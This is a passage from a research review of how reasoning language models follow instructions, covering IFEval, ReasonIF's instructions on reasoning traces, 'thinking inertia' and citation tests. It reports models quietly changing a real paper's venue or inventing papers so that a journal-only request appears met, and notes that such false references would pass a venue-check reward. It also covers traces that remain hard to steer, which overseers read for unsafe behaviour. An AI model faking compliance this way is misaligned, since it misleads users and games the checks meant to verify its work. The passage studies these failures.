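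*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its smallest model met 79.3% of IFEval's constraints with reasoning on and 82.1% with it off. But the comparison used random sampling for reasoning and greedy decoding for direct answers, so the 2.8-point drop may have come from the decoding rather than the reasoning.

All of these results use IFEval, and the split between planning and precision may not hold for other constraints. Senthil Kumar classes length control as a planning task, but thinking made Qwen3-32B worse at it in an internal test that Yang and colleagues describe. The test measures how close a model's creative writing comes to a given length. Qwen3-32B scored 73.5 with thinking and 87.3 without. Hitting a target is harder than staying above or below a limit, which may be why the result differs from IFEval's.

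*Inverse IFEval* (2025) also provides evidence against the idea that thinking hurts compliance with precision constraints, which a single slip can break. It tests instructions that go against a model's training habits, such as giving advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. On unusual formatting in English, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 57.9% and the non-thinking version 21.7%. These versions were trained separately and an LLM judge did the scoring, so the comparison is less controlled than switching thinking on and off in one model. It still suggests that thinking can help with exact form when the main difficulty is overriding a habit. ComplexIF's gains from reasoning, which came from switching thinking on in the same weights, also involved many constraints that a single wrong word would break.

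## Requests for journal articles only: compliance at the cost of accuracy

A program can check most of the constraints discussed so far, such as a ban on commas, by reading the response alone. Other constraints depend on facts outside the response. When a user asks for only peer-reviewed journal articles, the response contains only the model's statement of where each paper appeared, so the model can seem to comply by changing that statement. Altering a fact so that an answer appears to satisfy a constraint is called false compliance.

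Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, measured how often this happens with and without reasoning, using a task designed to provoke it.

### The task and the checks

The prompt asked for "10 famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on a topic in computer science. Niimi chose 25 topics in which researchers publish mostly at conferences, including diffusion models, federated learning and speculative decoding. A model that lists the best-known papers on these topics will break the journal-only rule.

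The experiment ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and with medium reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at its minimal and high thinking levels. Gemini's thinking can't be switched off completely, so its minimal setting may include some reasoning. Neither model had search tools. Each of the four conditions produced 250 references, ten per topic, for a total of 1,000.

The models had to give each article's authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, along with a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The prompt required them to fill in every field and allowed no explanation outside the fields.

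Twenty undergraduates checked the references, with one student assigned to each. They searched Google Scholar for the title and recorded the true publication details or "Not found". Niimi then reviewed the results and looked for later peer-reviewed versions of preprints (papers posted online before review), because a correct reference to a later journal version could otherwise have looked like an error.

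| Outcome | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that breaks the rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(The last row is the remainder. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, one of the study's tables gives 8.8% invented papers, but another counts 20 out of 250, which is 8.0%.)

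With little or no reasoning, the models broke the journal-only rule in 66% to 75% of cases, mostly by naming real conference papers. With reasoning, they broke it in only 13% to 26% of cases, but they also altered the details of real papers in 11% to 13% and invented papers in 11% to 12%. Of the 57 papers invented with reasoning, 25 were presented as surveys and 19 as IEEE journal articles. One was "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook" in *IEEE Access*, a journal that covers many fields. Niimi points out that a survey title is easy to make up for any topic and that such a journal could plausibly have published it.

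The increase in altered papers is fairly convincing. Across both models, the number rose from 29 to 59 out of 500, a difference of 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.8. Invented papers rose from 35 to 57, or 4.4 points, with a similar standard error. The true uncertainty is larger in both cases because references in the same list share a topic and come from a single run of the model.

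Reasoning mainly led the models to name journal articles instead of conference papers, as the user had asked. References with none of the three errors, which are presumably real journal articles, rose from 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. These increases account for 53 of the 62 percentage points by which GPT-5.2's violations fell, and 28 of the 40 for Gemini. Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations of the rule with distortions that are harder to detect, but that describes only a minority of the changes.

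Better recall may be part of the reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly. Details of less famous journal articles could be among them. Alternatively, the models may have been able to recall these articles without reasoning, and reasoning may only have made them follow the word "journal" more closely.

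### One altered reference

*Autoformer* (Wu et al., 2021) presented a forecasting method at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The correct reference is to the conference proceedings, volume 34, pages 22419–22430. In Niimi's experiment, a model running with reasoning gave the correct title, four authors and year, but placed the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, volume 35, issue 10, pages 1–15.

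Suppose a program checks the journal-only rule by looking up each reference's venue in a list of peer-reviewed journals. The false reference passes because *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* is on the list, and the correct one fails because it names conference proceedings. If developers used this check as a training reward, they would be rewarding the model for the false reference.

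Adding a check that the paper exists might not help. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) detects invented references by searching three databases and scoring the best match, with a weight of 0.6 on the title, 0.2 on the authors and 0.2 on the year. The altered Autoformer reference has all three right, so it would get the full score. Zhao, Tang and Qian's *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) also scores the venue, but with a weight of only 0.05. The altered reference would still score at least 0.95, above the 0.85 needed to count as existing.

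Both checks would give correct results, since the paper exists and the venue is a journal. The error is in matching the paper to that journal, so a program has to compare the stated venue with the one in the paper's database record. The volume number also reveals the error here, though a more careful alteration would have left no such clue. The dblp computer science bibliography lists volume 35 of *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* under 2023 and volume 33 under 2021.

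The Autoformer reference looks like exactly what the user wanted, so the problem is harder to notice than the keyword lists that some models learned to write when trained only on constraints. A user can see at once that a keyword list doesn't answer the question.

### Scoring form without truth

Niimi's figures show how misleading it could be to check only the stated venue. If every invented paper was assigned to a journal, the check would pass them all and reject only the open violations.

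| Condition | Would pass a venue check | None of the three errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 25.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 86.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 74.0% | 49.2% |

The check would overstate compliance in every condition, and by more when the models reasoned. Most of the benefit of reasoning is real, but the check would overstate it too, at 62 points instead of 53 for GPT-5.2 and 40 instead of 28 for Gemini. References that passed the check were no less trustworthy when the model had reasoned. With reasoning on, the share of them free of the three errors rose from about half to three quarters for GPT-5.2, and slightly, from 62% to 66%, for Gemini.

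This affects tests that constrain sources, dates or evidence. Such constraints are common in professional work. Niimi gives the example of a lawyer who asks for binding precedent and receives a real lower-court ruling presented as a Supreme Court decision. The problem doesn't undermine scores on IFEval or IFBench, whose constraints mostly concern the text itself.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap with a rule about dates. They asked four models without search tools for references to support an answer, and in one condition required every reference to fall within a given range of years. At most 2.6% of the references broke this rule, but the share that the researchers could match to a real paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

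The date rule may not have caused the whole drop. Every range ended in 2025 and most covered only a few years, and models recall recent papers less reliably, so they might have done badly on them even without an explicit rule. The low violation rate still shows that models can get the form of a reference right when they can't recall a suitable paper.

### Overall authenticity

Niimi also scored each reference for authenticity, ignoring the journal-only rule. A reference scored 2 if it cited a real paper accurately, 1 if it cited a real paper but got some details wrong, and 0 if the paper was invented.

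| | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |
| Some wrong details | 90 | 57 | 77 | 97 |
| Invented | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Average score | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.37 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.2's average rose by 0.08 and Gemini's fell by 0.20. If the references were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.06, so GPT-5.2's gain could easily be due to chance, but Gemini's loss probably isn't.

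Niimi attributes the contrast to Gemini's heavier use of distortion. But altered papers rose by 15 in both models, from 12 to 27 for GPT-5.2 and from 17 to 32 for Gemini. The models differed more in other mistakes, such as wrong authors or page numbers. If every altered paper scored 1, these mistakes fell from 78 to 30 for GPT-5.2 but rose only slightly for Gemini, from 60 to 65.

The table also weakens the claim that models stay accurate without reasoning, since 44% of GPT-5.2's references contained at least one error with reasoning off. The scale isn't ideal for measuring false compliance, because it deducts one point for a false journal, the same as for a wrong page number.

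### Deliberate changes or faulty memory

A wrong venue may have a cause other than the journals-only rule. In an earlier experiment, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 recent papers without restricting them to journals. Only 15 references were fully correct, while 68 had some wrong details and 17 were invented. The model reproduced titles and first authors far more easily than venues, which it tended to get right only for heavily cited papers.

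Such mistakes also appear in published papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 faulty references in papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and found that 27 mixed real and false details. One of them listed an ICLR paper as an EMNLP paper. Both are conferences, so a journal-only rule can't explain that error.

Two features of the 2026 results do suggest that the rule caused the errors. Conference papers presented as journal articles rose from 2.8% to 9.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.4% to 10.0% for Gemini, and Autoformer is so widely cited that the model probably knew where it was published. But the experiment had no condition without the rule, and Niimi didn't examine the reasoning traces. Researchers could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, where Autoformer was published. If it answered "NeurIPS", a memory error would be a much less likely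 explanation. The confidence ratings might also help, but the study doesn't report them.

Li and Gu (2026) studied another kind of task, problems that lack a necessary premise. They report in *AbstentionOPSD* that reasoning models often point out the missing premise in the trace, but then make up an assumption and answer based on it.

### No permission to decline

The prompt asked for exactly ten articles, required every field and ruled out explanations, so a model that couldn't think of ten suitable articles had no acceptable way to say so. Niimi excluded "I don't know" answers on purpose, but recommends that real systems allow them. The results therefore show what these models do when a truthful answer has to break an instruction. The models may behave differently when they can return a shorter list.

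Permission to leave fields blank may not be enough to prevent errors. The 2025 prompt let GPT-4.1 leave uncertain fields blank, and it still made many errors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference and counted refusals separately. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, but each of the other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2% of all responses and 21.3% of those in which it answered. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), models fabricated citations more than 60% of the time when no correct one existed, whether or not the prompt cued them to cite sources.

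Reasoning may make models less likely to decline. *AbstentionBench* (2025) and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) both found that reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than the ordinary assistants they were compared with. But *AbstentionBench* found that a system prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds of model. Niimi's experiment could be repeated with a sentence in the prompt allowing fewer than ten articles. If altered and invented papers nearly disappeared, the original prompt would be a bigger cause of them than the reasoning.

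Search tools would probably also help, since a model could look up where a paper appeared. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models web search along with the title and first author of each paper. Gemini 3 Flash named the right venue 94.7% of the time, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 84%. Across the three models, only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. The task was easier than Niimi's because the user had already chosen the paper and no rule gave the model a reason to change its venue.

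Niimi tested only two models, on one kind of request in one field, so the rates of 11% to 13% shouldn't be applied to other constraints or fields. In medicine, for example, most research appears in journals, so a journals-only rule would rarely exclude the best-known papers.

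## ReasonIF: instructions about the reasoning trace itself

The experiments so far mostly scored the final answer. In October 2025, Kwon and colleagues released ReasonIF to test whether models also follow instructions about how they reason. In the paper's opening example, a user asks DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 and to reason in fewer than five words. The model correctly answers 15, but its trace starts with "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which already breaks the limit.

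ReasonIF has 300 questions. They come from GSM8K, the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions, and two sets of science questions, the graduate-level GPQA-Diamond and the school-level ARC-Challenge. Each question has one instruction, chosen at random from six types:

| Type | Questions | What the trace must do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 52 | Use only the named language, such as Hindi or French |
| Word limit | 53 | Stay under a given number of words |
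| Disclaimer | 49 | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" |
| JSON | 47 | Put all the reasoning in JSON format |
| Capitals | 43 | Use only English capital letters |
| No commas | 56 | Contain no commas |

Simple programs check five of the six instruction types, and a language-identification tool checks the other. Kwon and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

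### The same instruction in the trace and in the response

Each model received the same questions and rules in two conditions. In the first, the prompt told the model to think step by step and to format its reasoning according to the rule, and the program checked only the trace. In the second, the prompt told the model to write its reasoning in the main response, between two labels, and to follow the rule there. ReasonIF tested six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. It left out commercial models because their interfaces did not return the traces.

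On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in the trace and 57.3% in the response. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 did best in both, with 25.0% and 78.7%.

No model wrote a trace entirely in JSON or entirely in capitals on any of the 90 questions, out of 300, that came with one of these instructions. However, the researchers' blog post, Together AI's *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), reports that the best model succeeded a few percent of the time. In its responses, as opposed to its traces, GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction 75% of the time.

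Language was the easiest instruction. Every model scored above 27% on it, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%. The language instruction applies to 52 traces, or 17.3% of the benchmark, and no model scored above 25% overall, so R1 earned at least two thirds of its score from this instruction. Its perfect score may not hold in other tests. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 tended to reason in English when told to reason in French, which is the required language for 11 of ReasonIF's questions. The discrepancy may come from different versions of R1 or from the wording of the prompt.

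*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* found a similar gap with IFEval's constraints. Qwen3-14B met 89.9% of them in its answers but only 38.2% in its traces. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B met almost as many in its traces, 33.9%, which suggests that both models met many of the constraints by accident. A long trace easily meets a 300-word minimum, for example. IFEval's prompts also ask for a constrained response, so one could reasonably read them as exempting the trace.

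ReasonIF's wording allows that misunderstanding, because "reasoning" can also mean the explanation shown to the user. Together AI's post shows GPT-OSS-120B solving a geometry problem under an instruction to reason only in Spanish. The model works through the problem in English and ends its trace with "Let's produce Spanish reasoning then final answer." It seems to have planned to follow the instruction in its response. To test for this problem, Kwon and colleagues explicitly told three models to put their reasoning between the markers that enclose the trace, and compliance hardly changed. But the test included neither GPT-OSS model, so the misunderstanding may still have lowered those models' scores.

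The model also has an advantage when the rule applies to the response, because it has already solved the problem in its trace and only has to present the solution under the rule. In the trace, it has to find the solution and follow the rule at the same time. This difference may explain part of the gap, since IFBench's multi-turn results suggested that models may find it easier to apply a constraint to finished text.

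### What a model would score by ignoring the instructions

Some traces comply even if the model takes no notice of the instruction. Of the 52 language questions, 14 (27%) ask for English, which these models generally use by default. The researchers set each word limit at the 20th percentile of trace lengths without any instruction, so about a fifth of ordinary traces would be short enough. If ordinary traces never satisfy the other four instructions, a model that ignored everything would score:

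(14 + 0.2 × 53) / 300 = 24.6 / 300 = 8.2%

The average of 15.6% is only about 7 points above this floor, which means the models obeyed roughly 8% of the instructions they would otherwise have broken (7.4 / 91.8). GPT-OSS-20B scored 11%, about 1.6 standard errors above the floor, so it may have ignored the instructions almost completely.

The floor is uncertain because the paper describes the word limit in two ways. According to the main text, each model had its own limit for each source of questions, but according to the appendix, the limits came from GPT-OSS-120B, which typically wrote the shortest traces of the six models. If the appendix is right, a wordier model would rarely meet the limit by accident, and its floor would be closer to 14/300, or 4.7%.

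Later results on the same benchmark support the appendix. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, tested Qwen3-32B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni before training them:

| Type | Expected if ignored | Nemotron | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 27% | 27% | 44% |
| Word limit | 20% or less | 13% | 0% |
| Disclaimer | 0% | 3% | 7% |
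| JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No commas | about 0% | 4% | 26% |
| Overall | 5–8% | 8% | 13% |

Qwen3-32B never met the word limit, which would be strange if the limit were based on its own traces. It responded to some other instructions, particularly the ban on commas. Nemotron, a 2026 model, scored no better overall than a model that ignored every instruction. It scored 27% on the language instruction, exactly the share of questions that ask for English.

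The floor is probably higher for the response, since a solution is usually much shorter than the trace behind it. One competition problem has a limit of 860 words, which few explanations would reach. If every response met its word limit by default, a model that ignored all the instructions would score (14 + 53) / 300, or 22%. The difference between the two floors could then explain 14 of the 42 points between the response and the trace. A large gap would remain, because the difference in floors can't explain the results for the JSON and capitals instructions, which neither a trace nor a response would satisfy by accident.

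### Harder questions

Kwon and colleagues also report that models follow instructions in the trace less often on harder questions. For each model, they calculated accuracy and compliance on each of the five question sources and correlated the two. The correlation averaged 0.78 across the six models, ranging from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B.

However, each correlation is based on only five points, so a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.98. A single correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the six do.

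The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions with the same instructions. The researchers assigned instructions at random, but each source has only 53 to 73 questions, or about ten per instruction type. If GSM8K happened to get more of the language instructions and AIME more of the capitals instructions, every model would seem to comply better on GSM8K, the easier source.

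Longer traces could also explain the pattern, since they give a model more chances to write a comma or switch languages. The correlations stayed positive after the researchers adjusted for length, but the average fell to 0.62. DeepSeek-R1's fell to 0.10 and Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.86 to 0.34. Five data points are too few to separate the effects of difficulty and length with confidence.

Qi and Chen's study provides better evidence, though it covers only language instructions. It used 370 questions, each in 11 languages. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning used the requested language in its own reasoning 94.0% of the time on school mathematics, but only 46.3% on AIME problems and 42.3% on GPQA's science questions. All six models complied most often on the school problems.

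The problem seems to affect responses too. The gap between Qwen3-235B's compliance in the response and in the trace shrank from 69.8 points on GSM8K to 26.2 on AIME. Since its compliance in the trace was already low, its compliance in the response must have fallen sharply. MathIF found a similar drop in compliance from GSM8K to AIME.

### A second attempt

When a model broke an instruction in its reasoning trace, Kwon and colleagues pointed out the failure, showed the model its previous trace and asked the question again. Compliance in the trace rose by 16.6 points on average and by as much as 23.7 points, for DeepSeek-R1, but it stayed below 45% for every model.

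Some of this gain would occur without any better understanding of the instructions. If a fifth of traces meet the word limit by chance, retrying the failures would add almost 3 points to the overall score (0.2 × 0.8 × 53 / 300). The model's input also included its earlier reasoning, so it often needed fewer words the second time. Compliance improved most on the word limit, and the researchers warn against reading this as a real improvement in following instructions.

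The feedback also said that the failure was "in the reasoning trace", which the original prompt had not made explicit. This may have helped models that had misunderstood where the rule applied. A useful control would put the same words in the first prompt for all six models and give no feedback.

### Fine-tuning on compliant traces

Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own reasoning traces from other prompts, rewritten to follow the instructions. Programs edited the traces for capitals, JSON, commas and disclaimers, while GPT-4o translated or shortened the rest. About 95% of the rewritten traces complied, but only 72% of those with a word limit did.

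| Training | Compliance in the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 examples | 27% | 73% |
| All 953 examples | 44% | 68% |

After the shorter run, compliance rose from zero to 35% for capitals, 14% for disclaimers and 9% for JSON. Compliance with word limits fell, perhaps because so many of those examples were faulty, but rose to 38% after the longer run. The 4-point loss of accuracy after the shorter run could be due to chance. The 9-point loss after the longer run is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real.

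The researchers attribute the loss to overfitting, since the training prompts differed from the test questions. The loss could also arise because obeying the instruction makes the problem harder to solve. A model may reason less well in Hindi or inside JSON than in its usual style, and after training it follows such instructions more often.

Qi and Chen's study gives some support to the second explanation because it changed the language of the trace without changing the model's weights. The researchers began each trace with a sentence in the requested language saying that the model would think in that language. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this raised compliance on AIME from 46.3% to 97.9% but lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0%. On school mathematics, where the model already complied on most questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

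More training in a language may remove this loss of accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that models never reasoned in Greek when given a Greek question, but GPT-OSS-20B did so about 98% of the time after training on Greek traces. The remaining effect of the language on accuracy was estimated at 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Training a model to follow instructions in its trace can also make it follow them less often in its answer. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples with instructions such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein raised its compliance with IFEval's constraints in the trace from 39.3% to 76.3%, even though none of the training instructions were of IFEval's types. But with the same added weights, compliance in the answer fell from 87.0% to 47.5%, so the paper used separate weights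 for the answer.

Yakovleva and colleagues trained models on much smaller corrections. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a trace for a question with an instruction.
2. An editor finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The editor is a program for simple rules and GPT-5 for the rest.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor steps in again if necessary, up to ten times.
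4. Training makes the replacement tokens more likely, while a penalty keeps the rest of the model's writing close to the original.

For example, if the model starts in English when it should reason in Chinese, the editor changes the opening to Chinese and the model continues from there. The average correction is shorter than two tokens. In one version of the method, the researchers prepare all the corrections in advance, while in the other they keep making new ones from the model's latest mistakes.

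The table compares these versions with other ways of training Qwen3-32B. The unseen instructions require a particular structure in the trace, such as a comparison of two approaches. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Training | ReasonIF compliance | Compliance with unseen instructions | IMO-AnswerBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating whole corrected traces | 40% | 5% | 61% |
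| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections prepared in advance | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections updated during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The first two rows after the baseline show why the choice of training text matters. The corrected traces were mostly Qwen's own writing, so imitating them in full gave little weight to the few corrected tokens. Imitating GPT-5 taught Qwen to comply well but lowered its score on the olympiad problems by 18 points, perhaps because GPT-5's reasoning style did not suit Qwen.

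GRPO can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, so compliance with the JSON instruction stayed at zero for both Qwen and Nemotron. An editor avoids this problem by supplying the missing text.

The score of 97% is for the six instruction types used in training. On unseen instructions, the same model scored 34%, half the score of the model trained on corrections prepared in advance. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the updated corrections focused increasingly on the last remaining mistakes with the six training types. High compliance on the types used in training is therefore a poor guide to compliance on new ones, as it was for IFEval and IFBench.

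The researchers removed the reasoning instruction before measuring accuracy, so these figures show that training did little damage to the model's ordinary reasoning, but not whether following the instruction lowers accuracy. To test that, they would need to score the answers the model gives after complying with an instruction to reason in capitals or in JSON, for example.

### Why models ignore instructions in the trace

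Kwon and colleagues suggest that the cause is how developers train reasoning models. Large-scale reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and developers pay little attention to the form of the traces. A model can then learn whatever style of reasoning leads to correct answers, without learning to change it when a user asks.

Results from a different test fit this explanation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that one small model's compliance in the trace fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Longer reasoning could still be the cause, since OpenAI also found that models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and then carried on, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause.

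Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that models tend to begin their traces in nearly fixed ways, whatever the instruction, which may partly explain these failures. One trace in Together AI's post opens with "Okay, so I have this problem". That opening alone would break the instructions on capitals, JSON and commas, even if the rest of the trace complied. The distance hypothesis from MathIF can't explain a failure this early, because the model has only just read the instruction.

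The fine-tuning results also suggest that models lack the habit of complying more than the ability. Training Qwen3-32B on only a few tokens per trace raised its compliance with the instruction to reason in capitals from zero to 96%, which would be unlikely if the model had been unable to reason that way.

### Reasons to want compliant traces

Kwon and colleagues argue that users benefit from being able to control how a model reasons. People can check a trace more easily in their own language, and a word limit keeps costs down. Engineers could use programs to check a trace in JSON, though valid JSON can still contain bad reasoning. They also expect compliant traces to reduce reward hacking, where a model uses shortcuts to get a high score, and to make models harder to manipulate. ReasonIF doesn't test either of these two benefits. Others, including OpenAI, value traces that are hard to steer,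 because overseers read them for signs of unsafe behaviour.

Privacy is a more concrete reason. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* told models not to repeat passwords or confidential information in their traces. Qwen3-14B's privacy score for the trace (100% minus the leak rate) rose from 12% to 90% after training on general instructions unrelated to privacy.

A controllable trace might also improve the answer. Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to draft a response in its trace, check the draft against the user's constraints and revise it if needed. The original model never completed this procedure when asked, while the trained model did so 92% of the time. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint, the share of answers that complied rose from 85% to 96% for constraint types used in training. For other types it fell from 93% to 91%, which could be chance. The trained model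 flagged and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke a constraint, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it fixed about 11% of its faulty drafts. This figure was low mainly because the model missed violations when reviewing its drafts.

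## Telling models to think less or not at all

A user who wants a quick reply may ask a model to reason briefly or not at all, and many models have a setting that turns their thinking off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of instruction with the setting and found that several models still worked through mathematics problems in their visible answers.

They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. BoolQ and StrategyQA supplied yes-or-no questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro supplied multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K and MATH supplied mathematics problems with no options to choose from. Every prompt asked for the final answer in a box. The six conditions were:

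| Thinking setting | What the researchers added |
|---|---|
| On | Nothing |
| Off | Nothing |
| Off | "Think step by step." |
| Off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Off | The first words of the response: "The answer is", then an open box |

For Gemini, "off" means its minimal setting. Only the Qwen models and DeepSeek ran in the last condition.

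The study didn't test telling a model not to reason while its thinking was on, so it can't show whether a model would then leave its reasoning trace empty. The closest evidence is ReasonIF's word limits, which Qwen3-32B never met without extra training.

### Finding reasoning in the answer

With thinking off, there was usually no trace to inspect, so the researchers looked at the response. Their strictest measure counts a response as a bare answer only if it has nothing of substance outside the boxed answer. But extra text isn't always reasoning, since a model may write "The correct answer is" or restate the question. So they had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text before each answer contained a step of reasoning, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option.

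Five people labelled 600 responses and agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments an average of 98.8% of the time. A third had no text before the answer, so agreement on them was automatic, but the rate on the other 402 was still about 98%. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to be a reliable judge of visible reasoning, though neither measure can detect computation inside the network.

The table shows how often responses contained reasoning.

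| Questions | Thinking off | Thinking off, told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Mathematics, no options | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The overall rate of 62.0% gives too much weight to two models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B answered every mathematics problem while the others answered a sample, so these two produced 61% of the responses. Despite the instruction, Qwen3-4B reasoned in 97.8% of its responses, Qwen3-235B in 98.9% and Qwen3-32B in 56.7%. These figures imply that DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and Gemini together reasoned in about 18% of theirs. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction on nearly every mathematics problem, giving only the answer.

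### The setting and the instruction

To turn thinking off in Qwen3, the software inserts an empty reasoning trace every time. The trace doesn't control how the model writes its answer, and a model trained on worked solutions will probably write one there. An instruction can cover the answer too, but it works only if the model follows it.

This explains why the setting alone removed almost no reasoning from mathematics answers. A user can also undo much of the setting's effect by asking for reasoning. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B gave only the answer for 98% of BoolQ's questions, but for just 2% when the prompt added "Think step by step."

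*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found the same leak in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. With thinking off, 92% to 100% of their answers to mathematics and science questions contained reasoning, according to a judge. Training in both modes is part of the cause. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained in both modes instead of only on direct answers, its MATH-500 answers with thinking off grew from 430 tokens to 2,971, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 77%.

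Developers can reduce the leak. In another comparison, the researchers trained a model first on reasoning and then on a mixture of reasoning and direct answers, using more data than their original method. With thinking off, answers shrank from 1,086 tokens to 586, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

### Wording and position

Lei and colleagues intended "do not explain" as a milder request than "without any reasoning", but it seems to have suppressed more reasoning on the MATH problems. Under the milder wording, all three Qwen models wrote text less related to the question and solved fewer problems. Qwen3-32B solved 36.9%, compared with 66.1% under the stricter wording. It may have been easier for the models to write a short lead-in than to write nothing before the answer.

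Starting the model's response for it worked better than telling it not to reason, at least for the larger Qwen models. Qwen3-235B gave bare answers to about 1% of mathematics problems when told not to reason, but to 94% when its response already began with "The answer is" and an open box. When the researchers put the same opening in the user's message, it gave no bare answers. Given the same start to its response, Qwen3-4B filled in the box but then reasoned anyway in 99% of its responses.

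Average math accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% when the researchers started the response this way. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted only the first boxed answer even if the model later corrected itself. DeepSeek also left the first box empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable in about a third of its responses across all benchmarks.

### Why mathematics problems are different

Lei and colleagues use "thinking inertia" for visible reasoning that persists when thinking is off and becomes more common as the range of possible answers widens. They suggest that a model needs more intermediate steps to construct an answer than to choose one from a list.

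To test this, they rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms. One proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and the other gave no options. With thinking off and no further instruction, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 87.0% of its responses to the original questions, 36.9% of those to questions with a proposed answer, and 90.1% of those to questions without options.

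A proposed answer clearly made a difference, but removing the options added only 3 points. The much larger gap between multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems in the main results must therefore have another cause, most likely the subject, since both benchmarks without options consist of mathematics. Every MMLU question has four options, yet with thinking off, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave bare answers to 94.5% and 100% of sociology questions and to none of the high-school mathematics questions.

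The need to calculate explains these results better than the range of possible answers does. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking open questions that need no calculation, such as "What is the capital of Peru?" If models answered those in one word, the range of possible answers would matter little.

### What the extra reasoning costs and gains

Models that obeyed the instruction not to reason usually became much less accurate on mathematics. The table compares responses with and without the instruction, with thinking off in both cases.

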